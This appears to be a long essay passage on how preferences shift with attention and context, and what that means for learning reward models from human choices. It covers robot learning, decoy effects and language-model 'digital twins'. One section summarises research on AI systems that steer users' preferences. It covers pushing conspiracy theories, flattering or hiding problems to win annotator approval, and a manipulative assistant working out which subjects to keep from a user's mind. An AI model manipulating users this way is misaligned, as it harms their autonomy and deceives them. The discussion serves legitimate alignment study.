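People often correct a robot by pushing its arm, which changes many things at once. Pulling the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes keeping the robot's motion fixed and letting the person move objects in a virtual scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Only the moved objects can then explain the improvement.

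In the most relevant test, the robot needed to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. The researchers trained four models on either corrections to the robot's motion or examples in which the laptop moved away, with five random seeds for each number of examples. With the motion corrections, all four models learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than the laptop itself. With the examples in which the laptop moved, a model that used the arm's position relative to each object learned something close to the correct rule. Two models based on graphs of the scene learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method failed to connect the rule with the laptop. Better data therefore helped only when the model could represent the relevant feature.

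They also tested a rule to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. They used corrections with the open cup and an equal number of examples marked "no preference" with the closed one. The graph-based models had almost no error for the closed cup. The older method had no information about whether a cup was open, so it learned the same rule for both.

The evidence is preliminary, because Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study. It is also debatable whether an environment edit is a choice without a reason. The person decides to move the laptop and not the cup, which comes close to saying that the laptop is the problem. CRED is a purer example of learning from choices, because the program selects what to vary and the person only picks a favourite.

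### What better comparisons can't settle

Well-designed comparisons can reveal people's reasons without asking for them when developers know the candidate features, can vary them separately, and can count on people to notice them. The toy boxes meet all these conditions, and a robot on a tabletop often comes close. Chatbot answers are harder because a developer can hardly make an explanation more thorough without also making it longer. When two properties can't be varied separately, no comparison of options can show which one mattered, though a person may be able to say which one they had in mind.

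Attention is a problem even when developers can vary every feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model the probability that someone demonstrates a movement $\tau$ as

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the amount of feature $i$, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ affects behaviour. A person who cares a lot about the laptop but is busy keeping a cup upright will behave like someone who doesn't care about the laptop at all. More demonstrations given in the same distracted way can't distinguish them.

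Their remedy is for the robot to name the feature it is unsure about and ask for another demonstration. They tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm, after telling everyone that the robot should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test set. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far. The differences are small but statistically significant. The gain depended partly on a learning rule that assumes people attend to whatever the robot names.

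Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, apply the same idea to comparisons. Their program discards what it learned about the neglected features, so its questions concentrate on them. A message also tells the person which features to focus on. In simulation, changing the program's starting beliefs improved results by 13.0% after five questions, compared with standard active learning. In a study with 12 people, the revised beliefs and the message each helped, and the two together helped more.

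The message also had a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, results with the message improved at first and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature.

This is a deeper problem for anyone who thinks that reasons shift with context, because being asked a question is also a context. Even without a message, comparing two routes that differ only in their distance from a laptop will probably make people think about the laptop. Their answers then show how much they care about that distance when they are thinking about it, but not whether they would have thought of it unprompted. That is probably what the owner of a robot carrying hot coffee wants it to learn, but it could be quite misleading for a supermarket trying to predict what people will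 buy.

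## Which view explains changes of preference

A question about a laptop can change what someone prefers without giving them new information. Standard choice theory can't explain this, because it assumes that a rational person's preferences over fully described outcomes never change. Their preferences over actions change only when they learn more about where the actions lead. Dietrich and List (2011) argue in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* that this theory leaves out too much. They mention a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and someone who gives up racist preferences after bonding with a new neighbour. Both probably learned something, but it is hard to believe that new facts explain the whole change.

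### New facts or a new focus

The person who gave up rich food after developing gallstones could be an example of either kind of change. Suppose they value the taste of a rich meal at 2, a painful attack at −10, and a plain meal at 0. If they used to put the chance of an attack after a rich meal at 5%, the meal was worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to them. If they now put the chance at 40%, the meal is worth 2 − 4 = −2, so they choose the plain one. In this case, they value taste and comfort as before but have learned how risky rich food is for them.

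On the salience account, someone who gives up rich food may have known all along that it could cause attacks, but now focuses on health instead of taste. The two explanations predict different behavior if an operation ends the attacks. Someone who had only learned about the risk should go back to rich food, while someone who now thinks about food purely in terms of health may not.

Dietrich and List's 2011 model allows for both. It places each alternative on several dimensions, such as the convenience and fuel efficiency of a car, and adds up the values of the salient ones, much like the weights in the cake example. A change of focus changes which dimensions count, while new information changes, through Bayesian updating, how probable the person thinks it is that an alternative has a given position on a dimension.

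Suppose an SUV scores 8 for convenience and 2 for efficiency, and a small car scores 5 for convenience and 7 for efficiency. A buyer who considers only convenience prefers the SUV, 8 to 5. If efficiency becomes salient too, the buyer prefers the small car, 12 to 10. A buyer who considered both from the start, but wrongly gave the SUV 6 for efficiency, would switch to the small car after learning the true score. The same correction would not sway a buyer who considers only convenience, because information about a property changes a preference only if the property matters to the person at the time.

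Dietrich and List think many real buyers changed their focus, since everyone already knew that SUVs used a lot of petrol. They concede that energy costs were also rising, and only presume that a change would remain after controlling for these costs.

### The drinker outside the bar

A man fighting an alcohol addiction stays out of a bar because he expects to want wine once he is inside. Dietrich and List use this case to show what the informational account can't easily explain. Suppose being sober is worth 4 to him, company 2 and the taste of wine 5, and the taste is salient only inside the bar.

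| Plan | Value as he sees it outside | Value as he sees it inside |
|---|---|---|
| Go home | 4 | 4 |
| Go in and drink juice | 6 | 6 |
| Go in and drink wine | 2 | 7 |

Outside, his favourite plan is to go in and drink juice. If he goes in, however, he will order wine, the option he now ranks last. His weights stay the same throughout, but his preferences are dynamically inconsistent, meaning that he will not want to carry out the plan he now thinks best. If he foresees this, he knows he can only choose between going home and drinking wine, so he commits himself by going home.

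Learning could not produce this pattern in a Bayesian. Let $d$ be the value of drinking minus the value of abstaining. What he expects now is the average of what he will expect after each possible piece of news:

$$E[d] = \sum_{\text{news}} P(\text{news}) \, E[d \mid \text{news}].$$

If he is certain that whatever he learns in the bar will make $d$ positive, then its average is already positive, and he should want the wine before he goes in.

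We could instead keep his preferences fixed and subtract 3 for the effort of refusing wine. Going in for juice is then worth only 3, which explains why he goes home. But it also implies that he would still choose juice over wine, by 3 to 2, if a friend dragged him in. The two accounts therefore predict different choices once he is inside, which we could observe, but not by watching him walk past. A reward model fitted only to his evenings at home might assign a low value to company, even though he would happily meet his friends in a café that serves no alcohol.

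Dietrich and List add that a Bayesian can't unlearn things, so many preference changes would be irreversible if information caused them all. But new information can reverse a preference without any unlearning, as when people change their minds about taking an umbrella each time the weather changes. The argument does work for someone who keeps switching when nothing relevant in the world has changed. A further objection is that a purely informational account requires people to have beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely described outcomes, including ones that had never occurred to them.

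### Whether shifting salience can explain anything

A critic could complain that the theory is too flexible, since we can always say that a different property has caught someone's attention. Dietrich and List already require a change in salience to go with an observable change in context, such as a new social role or an illness. They answer that anyone who applies the theory then has to supply three hypotheses:

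- which sets of properties can be salient together
- which of those sets each context makes salient
- how the person weighs combinations of properties.

The theory, a hypothesis about which properties each context makes salient, and a hypothesis about which properties the person likes together determine what the person will prefer in every context. Suppose we hypothesise that a bakery window makes only sweetness salient and that a customer likes sweetness. The customer should then choose a sweet unhealthy cake over a plain healthy one. If they don't, we must give up either the theory or one of the hypotheses. Dietrich and List point out that scientists in other fields face the same choice when a prediction fails.

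Even one hypothesis can rule out some preferences. Suppose at most three properties can be salient to a person at once. Each option has or lacks each property, so there are at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The person must be indifferent between options with the same combination, so their preferences can have at most eight levels. Someone who ranked nine ice creams from best to worst, without ties and in a single state of mind, would refute the hypothesis.

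If every context makes the same properties salient, the person's preferences should never change with the context. If the weighing relation is separable, adding the same property to two options should never reverse the preference between them, as long as the same properties stay salient.

Dietrich and List call these toy examples, and their predictions are fairly easy to evade. The limit of eight assumes yes-or-no properties, but sweetness and price come in many degrees. Ranking nine ice creams also takes time, and a person's focus may shift along the way. A failed prediction would show that people can attend to more than three properties, but not whether salience changes preferences.

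A more useful test would be to state in advance which context will make which property salient, and then look for the predicted reversal. The 2011 paper illustrates why the prediction has to come first. If its axioms are read as requirements for a correct list of dimensions, any violation means the modeller chose the wrong list, and no choice could count against the theory.

### Paying people for blood

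Titmuss compared blood donation in Britain and the United States, which differ in many ways besides payment. Mellström and Johannesson tested his claim with a field experiment in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2005). One group could become blood donors without pay, a second could do so for 50 Swedish kronor (about $7), and a third could either take the 50 kronor or give it to charity. Among women, payment reduced the supply of donors by almost half, and the charity option fully reversed the fall. Among men, the three groups did not differ significantly.

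Adding up motives gives the wrong prediction for the women. If helping is worth 3, the money is worth 1 and the trouble of donating subtracts 2, then donating is worth 3 − 2 = 1 without payment and 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 with it, so payment could only make donating more attractive. But if the money stops someone from thinking about helping, donating is worth 1 − 2 = −1, and they stay at home.

New information doesn't explain the results very well either. An offer of money might suggest that giving blood is more unpleasant than people had thought. But the third group heard about the same 50 kronor, and the women in it were not put off.

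Fixed preferences could still explain the pattern if the women wanted to see themselves as generous, or wanted others to. Taking money would make them seem less generous, and giving it to charity would undo this. They would be like Pauline at the fruit basket, whose concerns stay the same while the polite choice changes. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from a change in salience. Reminding people about the patients when offering the money could do so. A reminder should bring donors back if they had stopped thinking about helping, but not if payment made the act look less generous.

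Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011) describes an experiment in which donors who got a surprise gift card after giving blood were less likely to donate again. The post suggests that they may have felt the gift undermined their altruistic intention. They may also just have learned to expect a card. The researchers found no decline in blood quality, although Titmuss had expected payment to cause one.

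### Changing minds in groups

Group discussion can change preferences by making other issues salient or by correcting beliefs. Suppose a voter prefers the party closer to their own position. Party X is 1 unit away on economic policy and 5 on social values, while Party Y is 3 away on economic policy and 1 on social values. The voter prefers X when only the economy is salient. If a discussion makes social values salient too, the total distances are 6 for X and 4 for Y, so the voter switches to Y. The voter would also switch if the discussion revealed that X's economic policy was much further away than they had thought.

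Dietrich and List list deliberation among the applications of their model but present no data on it. Their evidence from politics is about elections and comes from Miller and Schofield, who found that income and class strongly predicted how Americans voted in 1960, but that race and related social issues had become more important by 2000. Several states switched parties. This fits a change in salience, but the parties' positions may also have moved, and voters could have learned about that.

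To tell the two views apart in a discussion group, researchers would need to record each member's policy preference and beliefs about the policies before and after the discussion. If someone's preference changed but their beliefs didn't, information would be a poor explanation. The political scientist William Riker argued that skilled politicians win by getting people to see an issue along a different dimension, which would change their preferences without changing their beliefs about the policies.

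### The same question on different days

Some changes may have no reason behind them. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in another, all of whom had given at least 300 answers.

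In the larger study, three of the repeated pairs were easy, and people gave their own most common answer to these at least 99% of the time. The other three were controversial. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. The second would gain 20 years and had one elderly dependent, but had waited longer and would be able to work more afterwards. On the three controversial pairs, people gave their most common answer only 86% to 88% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin 20 times would match their own most common answer about 59% of the time. Only five of the 52 people always gave the same answer to each of the six pairs.

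New information is unlikely to have caused the changes in preference, since participants learned nothing more about the patients. Carelessness doesn't explain them well either, because inconsistent answers to the controversial pairs took longer than consistent ones, and participants who could go back and change an answer did so less than 2% of the time.

The best predictor of whether people changed their preference was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weight each person gave to each feature and used these weights to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, people were more consistent when their scores for the two patients were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This is what the Bradley-Terry model predicts if people have stable scores and choose with some random error. In this model, a stability of 86% corresponds to a gap of about 1.8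 between the scores.

Changing salience could produce the same result, because a small change of focus can reverse a close decision. But if someone's focus changes from day to day, their answers should agree more within a session than between sessions. Independent random errors would not produce this difference. The larger study showed participants each repeated pair twice per session, which makes this comparison possible. Boerstler and colleagues do not claim to have found a single cause.

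Other work on moral dilemmas supports the same conclusion. *How Stable Are Moral Judgments* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2022) describes a study in which people judged the same dilemmas three times. Changes between the first two rounds tended not to last until the third, and there was little sign that reasons or reflection had caused them. This is good evidence against learning as the explanation, because learned changes should last. It is weaker evidence against salience, because a person's focus can also return to where it was.

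A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026), found that changes in people's answers were not only random error. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions of kidney decisions. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found that two models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Errors independent of time would not produce this trend, although the correlation was only −0.12.

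People whose answers were stable also came to rely on fewer features. It looks like some properties became less salient to them, but they could equally have been getting tired or working out what they really think.

The least stable group appeared to change the importance of features a lot from session to session. I would be cautious about this result because the measure adds up the changes since the first session, so it can never fall, and random errors in 60 answers would also shift the estimated weights. Keswani and colleagues themselves conclude that choices alone don't show why people changed.

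### Interfaces that change the answers

If preferences depend on what people focus on, the design of a comparison task should affect what they choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people the rules of a driving game in which each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50. Participants then compared short clips of driving. The researchers kept these rewards the same and tried to influence whether participants added up the points in each clip or judged the decisions by their regret.

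In one experiment, 39 people saw the total points for each clip, 43 saw the regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody was told to use the numbers. In both groups that saw a number, people's choices shifted significantly towards the clips that were better by that measure.

Training also worked, in a study with ten people per group. But when people trained in one game and then judged clips from another, only the training in adding up points had a significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game was exhausting. People without training were already closer to judging by regret, which also left less room for improvement. Changing only the question had significant effects in some settings but not others.

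The differences between randomly assigned groups in the display experiment are too large to be explained by noise. Information and salience are harder to separate, because a number on the screen saves people a difficult calculation and also draws their attention to the result. Changing the question is the cleanest test of salience, since it adds no facts about the clips, but its effects were the least consistent. *Moral Preference Reversals* (2024) describes a similar effect outside machine learning, in experiments where moral judgements fully reversed when people had to express them through a different task.

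A model of salience would treat the interface as part of the context. Suppose one clip shows a car collecting a coin while driving away from the goal, and the other shows it driving straight towards the goal. Someone who judges the car's decisions picks the second clip. A program that assumes people add up points may infer from this choice that coins are worth less than they are. If the program accounted for what each interface led people to focus on, it could combine data from several interfaces without treating a difference in focus as a difference in values.

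The experiment told everyone what the points were worth, which made it easier to check whether an interface had changed only what people focused on. This is harder to check when annotators compare chatbot answers, because they bring their own values and there are no known correct answers to compare their choices against.

### Systems that change the people they learn from

A chatbot or recommender system can change its users' preferences while serving them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

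In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially objects to them and scores the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. By the third exposure, the gains outweigh the initial loss. What the system should do depends on whether it uses Bob's preferences from before or after he became a believer.

| Whose evaluation counts | Best action for the system |
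|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | show him conspiracy theories |
| Bob's at the end | show him conspiracy theories, even if there is only one step |
| Bob's at the start | leave him alone, or keep him a believer if he began as one |
| Every possible Bob's, compared with doing nothing | do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules of this kind. Each either can reward undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system may be unable to do anything useful. They suggest that ordinary chatbot training resembles scoring by the preferences a person has at the end, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters them or hides a problem can therefore score well.

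They also observe that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. For example, a system might introduce Bob to music that he dislikes at first and later loves. The numbers don't distinguish this from the conspiracy theories, but Bob's reasons do. The conspiracy theories led him to believe something false, whereas with the music he has begun to hear qualities that he used to miss.

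Carroll and colleagues leave open which changes in $\theta$ should count as changes of preference and note that current methods mix beliefs, moods and values. Using Dietrich and List's theory, we could divide $\theta$ into beliefs, salient properties and the weighing relation.

Another example from Carroll and colleagues shows how this could help. Alice asks her assistant to keep her off unhealthy food, and the assistant finds that she is more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health. If it does this with false reassurance, it has changed her beliefs, and correcting them might restore her original preference. If it keeps the subject out of her mind, a reminder might be enough. If she still prefers fast food after the correction and the reminder, she may really have changed how she weighs health against pleasure, which Dietrich and List's theory treats as fixed. A manipulative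 system could use the same model to work out which subjects to avoid.

Keswani and colleagues' later study shows that unstable preferences matter for prediction too. With one common type of reward model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable group, models trained on a single session also tended to become less accurate over time. Giving more weight to recent answers makes sense if people have learned something, and training methods that tolerate random errors make sense if the changes are noise. Neither approach suits the man outside the bar, because his latest choice predicts his next one no better than the choice before it. A system would need to know whether he is going to be inside.

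## Which view explains context effects

A shop can change which of two products people prefer by adding a third that hardly anyone buys. Rewording a label or telling customers that they will have to explain their decision can also change what they choose. These context effects are hard to explain with any theory that gives each option a fixed score.

### What a fixed score rules out

The Bradley-Terry model extends to a menu $S$ of any size by giving option A the share

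$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{\sum_{B \in S} e^{r(B)}}.$$

The odds of A over B are then $e^{r(A) - r(B)}$, whatever else is on the menu. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It implies a weaker property called regularity, which means adding an option never raises the share of an existing option.

The attraction effect, or decoy effect, breaks regularity. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, illustrate it with three beers.

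| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

In an attraction effect, adding the decoy makes people choose the target more often. The target is clearly better than the decoy because it costs the same and tastes better. The competitor tastes better still but costs more, so it beats the decoy only on taste. If the target and competitor each have a score of 0 and the decoy has a score of −3, the formula gives the target and competitor 50% each without the decoy and 48.8% each with it. Adding the decoy wouldn't increase the target's share under any choice of scores.

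In a compromise effect, an option does better once it becomes the middle one. Suppose a shop sells headphones for $50 and $100, and half of its customers choose each. It then adds a better pair for $150, which 20% of customers choose. If each pair has a fixed score, the first two should now get 40% each. If the $100 pair instead gets 48% and the $50 pair 32%, the odds between them have changed, which breaks independence. Regularity still holds, because it would fail only if the $100 pair rose above its original 50%.

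This distinction matters because a group of people with fixed but different tastes can break independence. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company paints some of its buses blue. The bus passengers divide between the two colours and the drivers keep driving, although a single set of scores would predict that the blue bus attracts both drivers and red-bus passengers. But no mixture of fixed tastes can break regularity. Adding an option doesn't make anyone with fixed tastes more likely to choose an existing one, so the existing option's average share can't rise. A decoy that raises the target's share is therefore stronger evidence against fixed scores than a middle option that gains only relative to its old rival.

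In a framing effect, as with the "80% fat-free" label, only the wording changes. In the best-known example, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people.

| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Share choosing the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | one-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds of saving nobody | 72% |
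| Deaths | 400 people will die | one-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds that all 600 do | 22% |

Both rows describe the same outcomes, so a model that scores outcomes has to make the same prediction for both. Later studies have usually found the shift too, though it was often smaller.

### Decoys, compromises and the search for reasons

Huber and his co-authors asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, each described by two attributes. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share increased in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The students chose the decoy only about 2% of the time.

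The effect was weaker when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had simply repeated their earlier answers.

One explanation they considered is that the decoy stretches the range of quality. The competitor's 20-point lead over the target may look smaller when quality runs from 40 to 70 than when it runs from 50 to 70. If so, a decoy with a quality of 30 should help the target even more, but extreme and moderate decoys of this kind both helped by about 13 points. Another explanation is that an extra price level draws attention to price, where the target is better. A beer with the target's quality at $2.20 adds such a level, but decoys of this type added only about 4 points, which wasn't statistically significant. People might also compare the options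 in pairs and count the wins, which would give the target an easy extra win over the decoy.

They contrasted these cases with a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. If the restaurant adds a more expensive one, the diner can order the dish that used to be the most expensive. This also breaks regularity, but the diner, like Pauline at the fruit basket, always cares about the same things. A fixed list of features can represent the diner if it includes "the most expensive dish on the menu".

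Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option with the best reasons behind it. Someone who can't decide whether price or quality matters more can still point out that the target is better than the decoy. This reason holds however one weighs price and quality, so it should be especially useful for defending a choice to someone whose tastes are unknown.

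Simonson recognised that it is easy to find a reason for almost any choice afterwards, and that the attraction effect was already known. He therefore used the theory to predict the compromise effect instead. A person who is unsure which attribute matters more can defend the middle option as combining both. In his experiments, brands tended to gain share when they became the middle option, as predicted. Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others.

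These results partly meet Gul and Pesendorfer's demand that a theory about the mind improve predictions of choices. The effect of an audience is especially informative because it changes what people choose while the menu stays the same.

However, it isn't always clear which option people see as the compromise. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) argues that people sometimes judge extremeness from the ratings themselves, not from the other options. For instance, headphones rated 60 for both sound and comfort may look balanced even if they aren't the middle option. Balance would then be an ordinary property of the headphones, which a fixed list could include.

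In *Reason-based choice* (1993), Shafir, Simonson and Tversky extended the idea beyond shopping. They proposed that people often look for reasons, and sometimes construct them, to resolve a conflict and justify their decision to themselves and others. An experiment by Tversky and Shafir illustrates this. Students imagined that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told that they had passed, 54% would buy it, as would 57% of those told that they had failed. Only 32% of those who didn't yet know their result would buy it.

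The averaging argument about the drinker outside the bar also implies that a student who would want the holiday after either result should want it beforehand. But a student who has passed can buy it to celebrate, and one who has failed can buy it as a consolation, while a student who doesn't know the result has neither reason yet.

### Where the effects fail

Another of Shafir's experiments concerned a custody dispute. One parent was average in every respect. The other had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but also travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When Shafir asked who should get custody, 64% chose the second parent. When he asked who should be denied it, 55% chose the same parent. If the wording made no difference, these figures would add up to 100%, but they add up to 119%.

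Shafir proposed that people look for good points when they choose and bad points when they reject, and the second parent had more of both. This fits the shifting-reasons view well, because the question determines which properties count. But when Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated all eight of the study's problems with 1,026 people in 2021, they found no consistent effect, and the average effect across the eight was close to zero.

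*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found no attraction effect in any of 19 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape drinks, and adding a watered-down grape drink lowered the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance, but an attraction effect would have raised the share.

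They then offered people the same options in two formats. For gambles, they showed the chance of winning either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. For televisions, they showed the picture quality either as a rating or as a photo.

| Options | Target's share without and with the decoy, using numbers | Target's share without and with the decoy, using pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 507 people | 14%, 28% | 24%, 26% |
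| Gambles, 791 people | 21%, 37% | 34%, 35% |
| Televisions, 240 people | 33%, 57% | 53%, 35% |

The attraction effect was large when the options were presented with numbers. When pictures were used instead, the decoy made almost no difference to choices between the gambles and seemed to make people less likely to choose the target television. That last result didn't recur in a survey of 4,033 people, in which the decoy again helped the target only when quality was given as a number.

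Frederick and colleagues also had people turn the pictures into numbers themselves before choosing. They found no attraction effect for gambles and a small one for televisions, from 34% to 41%.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that the effect occurs only when people are nearly indifferent between the target and the competitor and can easily see that the target beats the decoy. This is a reasonable defence of the effect's existence, but it implies that the effect is narrower than many textbooks suggest.

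The importance of numbers fits the idea that people look for reasons, since "the same price and ten points better" is easy to see and say. But stretching a range and comparing rates of exchange between price and quality also work best with numbers, so this evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. For reward models, decoys may matter little when people compare chatbot answers, which rarely come with two numerical ratings.

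### Language-model copies of shoppers

Companies have begun to use language models in place of people in market research, which raises the question of whether the models show these effects too. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. In one of their 19 studies, 501 people and their twins chose between printers, televisions and phone plans. The researchers wrote the menus for the study, so the menus couldn't have been in the model's training data.

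| | Attraction effect | Compromise effect |
|---|---|---|
| People | yes | no |
| Their digital twins | no | reversed |

The twins predicted 59% of individual choices on menus with a decoy, compared with 33% for random guessing. They could therefore be useful for predicting single choices but wrong about how choices change when a shop changes the menu. They also chose the target much more often than people did overall, which left less room for a decoy to increase its share.

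A separate study of defaults suggests that well-known experiments are a poor test of such models. In a famous organ-donation scenario with its original wording, 88% of twins were donors when donation was the default, compared with 61% of people. The default had a large effect on the twins but no significant effect on the people. In a lightly altered scenario about green energy, the pattern was reversed. Peng and colleagues think the twins were probably repeating material about the famous experiment from the model's training data.

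GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not perform significantly better than GPT-4.1, an older model, across the 19 studies as a whole. Anyone who replaces human annotators with simulated ones should probably test the simulated annotators on new menus first.

### Weights that follow what stands out

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer developed salience theory to explain how a menu can change the weights on attributes. People compare each attribute of an option with the average on the menu and give more weight to the attribute that stands out more. A simple measure of how much a value $a$ stands out from the average $\bar{a}$ is

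$$\sigma(a, \bar{a}) = \frac{|a - \bar{a}|}{a + \bar{a}}.$$

The same gap stands out less when the numbers are large. Their best-known example is a choice between two wines. A shop sells a shiraz for $10 and a syrah for $20, and a customer values their quality at 20 and 30. A restaurant charges $40 more for each. In both places, the syrah is worth 10 more and costs $10 more, so a customer who gave quality and price equal, fixed weights would be indifferent between the wines.

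In the shop, the average price is $15 and the average quality is 25. For the syrah, price stands out by 5/35 = 0.14 and quality by 5/55 = 0.09. Price also stands out more than quality for the shiraz. In the restaurant, the average price is $55, so the syrah's price stands out by only 5/115 = 0.04, and quality now stands out more than price for both wines. Suppose the less salient attribute gets half weight.

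| Place | Value of the shiraz | Value of the syrah | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 20/2 − 10 = 0 | 30/2 − 20 = −5 | shiraz |
| Restaurant | 20 − 50/2 = −5 | 30 − 60/2 = 0 | syrah |

The same mechanism can produce an attraction effect. If the shop adds a third wine with the syrah's quality but a price of $30, the average price rises to $20. The syrah's price then no longer stands out, so its quality gets full weight and its value becomes 30 − 20/2 = 20. The shiraz stays at 0 because its low price still stands out, so the customer switches to the syrah.

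A compromise effect is also possible, but it is sensitive to the third wine's price. If the third wine costs $30 and has a quality of 38, the customer chooses the syrah, which is now in the middle. If it costs $32 instead, the syrah's price stands out slightly more than its quality, and the customer goes back to the shiraz.

Salience theory is close to Dietrich and List's account of context-variant motivation, except that attributes gain or lose weight instead of dropping out. In the wine case, a rival explanation is that a diner might order the better wine to impress a companion, a stable concern that doesn't arise in the shop. One could test between them by adding $40 to every price in the shop. If salience is the explanation, customers there should start choosing the syrah.

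### Attention that moves during a decision

In decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend introduced in 1993, attention moves between attributes while a person is deciding. A shopper might think about price, then quality, then price again. At each moment, every option gains or loses support according to how it compares with the average of the others on the attribute the shopper is considering. This continues until one option's support reaches a threshold or time runs out.

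For larger menus, Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001) added competition between similar options. In simplified form, the support for option $i$ changes as follows:

$$P_i(t+1) = s\,P_i(t) + V_i(t+1) - \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}\,P_j(t).$$

Here $V_i$ is option $i$'s advantage on the attribute the person is currently attending to, $s$ is how much earlier support carries over, and $c_{ij}$ is how strongly options $i$ and $j$ suppress each other. More similar options suppress each other more strongly.

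Suppose we rate the attractiveness of three beers from 0 to 3.

| Beer | Price, quality | Advantage when attending to price | Advantage when attending to quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3, 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Competitor | 1, 3 | −2 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Decoy | 3, 0 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |

If the shopper gives the two attributes equal attention, the target and competitor gain support at the same average rate. The decoy breaks the tie through the last term of the formula. Suppose $c$ is 0.2 between the target and the decoy, and zero between the competitor and either of them. After one step, the decoy's average support is −0.5. On the next step, subtracting 0.2 × (−0.5) adds 0.1 to the target's support. Not counting support carried over, the target therefore gains 0.35 and the competitor gains 0.25.

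Marius Usher and James McClelland objected that suppression shouldn't work this way. They accepted that a weak option might stop suppressing its neighbour, but found the idea of it strengthening the neighbour odd.

In the compromise effect, the middle option is close enough to both extremes to suppress them, but the extremes are too far apart to suppress each other. Support for the two extremes therefore tends to rise together when support for the middle option falls, so they split the choices that don't go to the middle option.

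The theory predicts that these effects grow as people take longer to decide. Peng and colleagues found no compromise effect among their participants as a whole, but they did find a significant one among those who spent longer on their choices. They found no such pattern for the attraction effect. The compromise result is only mild support for the theory, because people who take longer may also just be more careful.

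Decision field theory falls between the fixed-features and shifting-reasons views. In this theory, the shopper's attention shifts from second to second, but the menu doesn't change how much attention each attribute gets overall. In the beer example, shifting attention isn't enough to create the attraction effect, because the two beers stay tied until similar options compete.

### When adding up attributes fails

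A mathematical result from October 2026 makes a related point about the compromise effect. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, study a rule in which people pay a certain amount of attention to each attribute and give an option credit for its rank on each one. With $n$ options, the best on an attribute gets $n$ points and the worst gets 1. For a set $A$ of attributes, the probability of choosing $x$ is

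$$p(x) = \frac{2}{n(n+1)\,|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \gamma(a)\, V(x, a),$$

where $\gamma(a)$ is the attention to attribute $a$ and $V(x,a)$ is the number of points. Any probability left over goes to choosing nothing.

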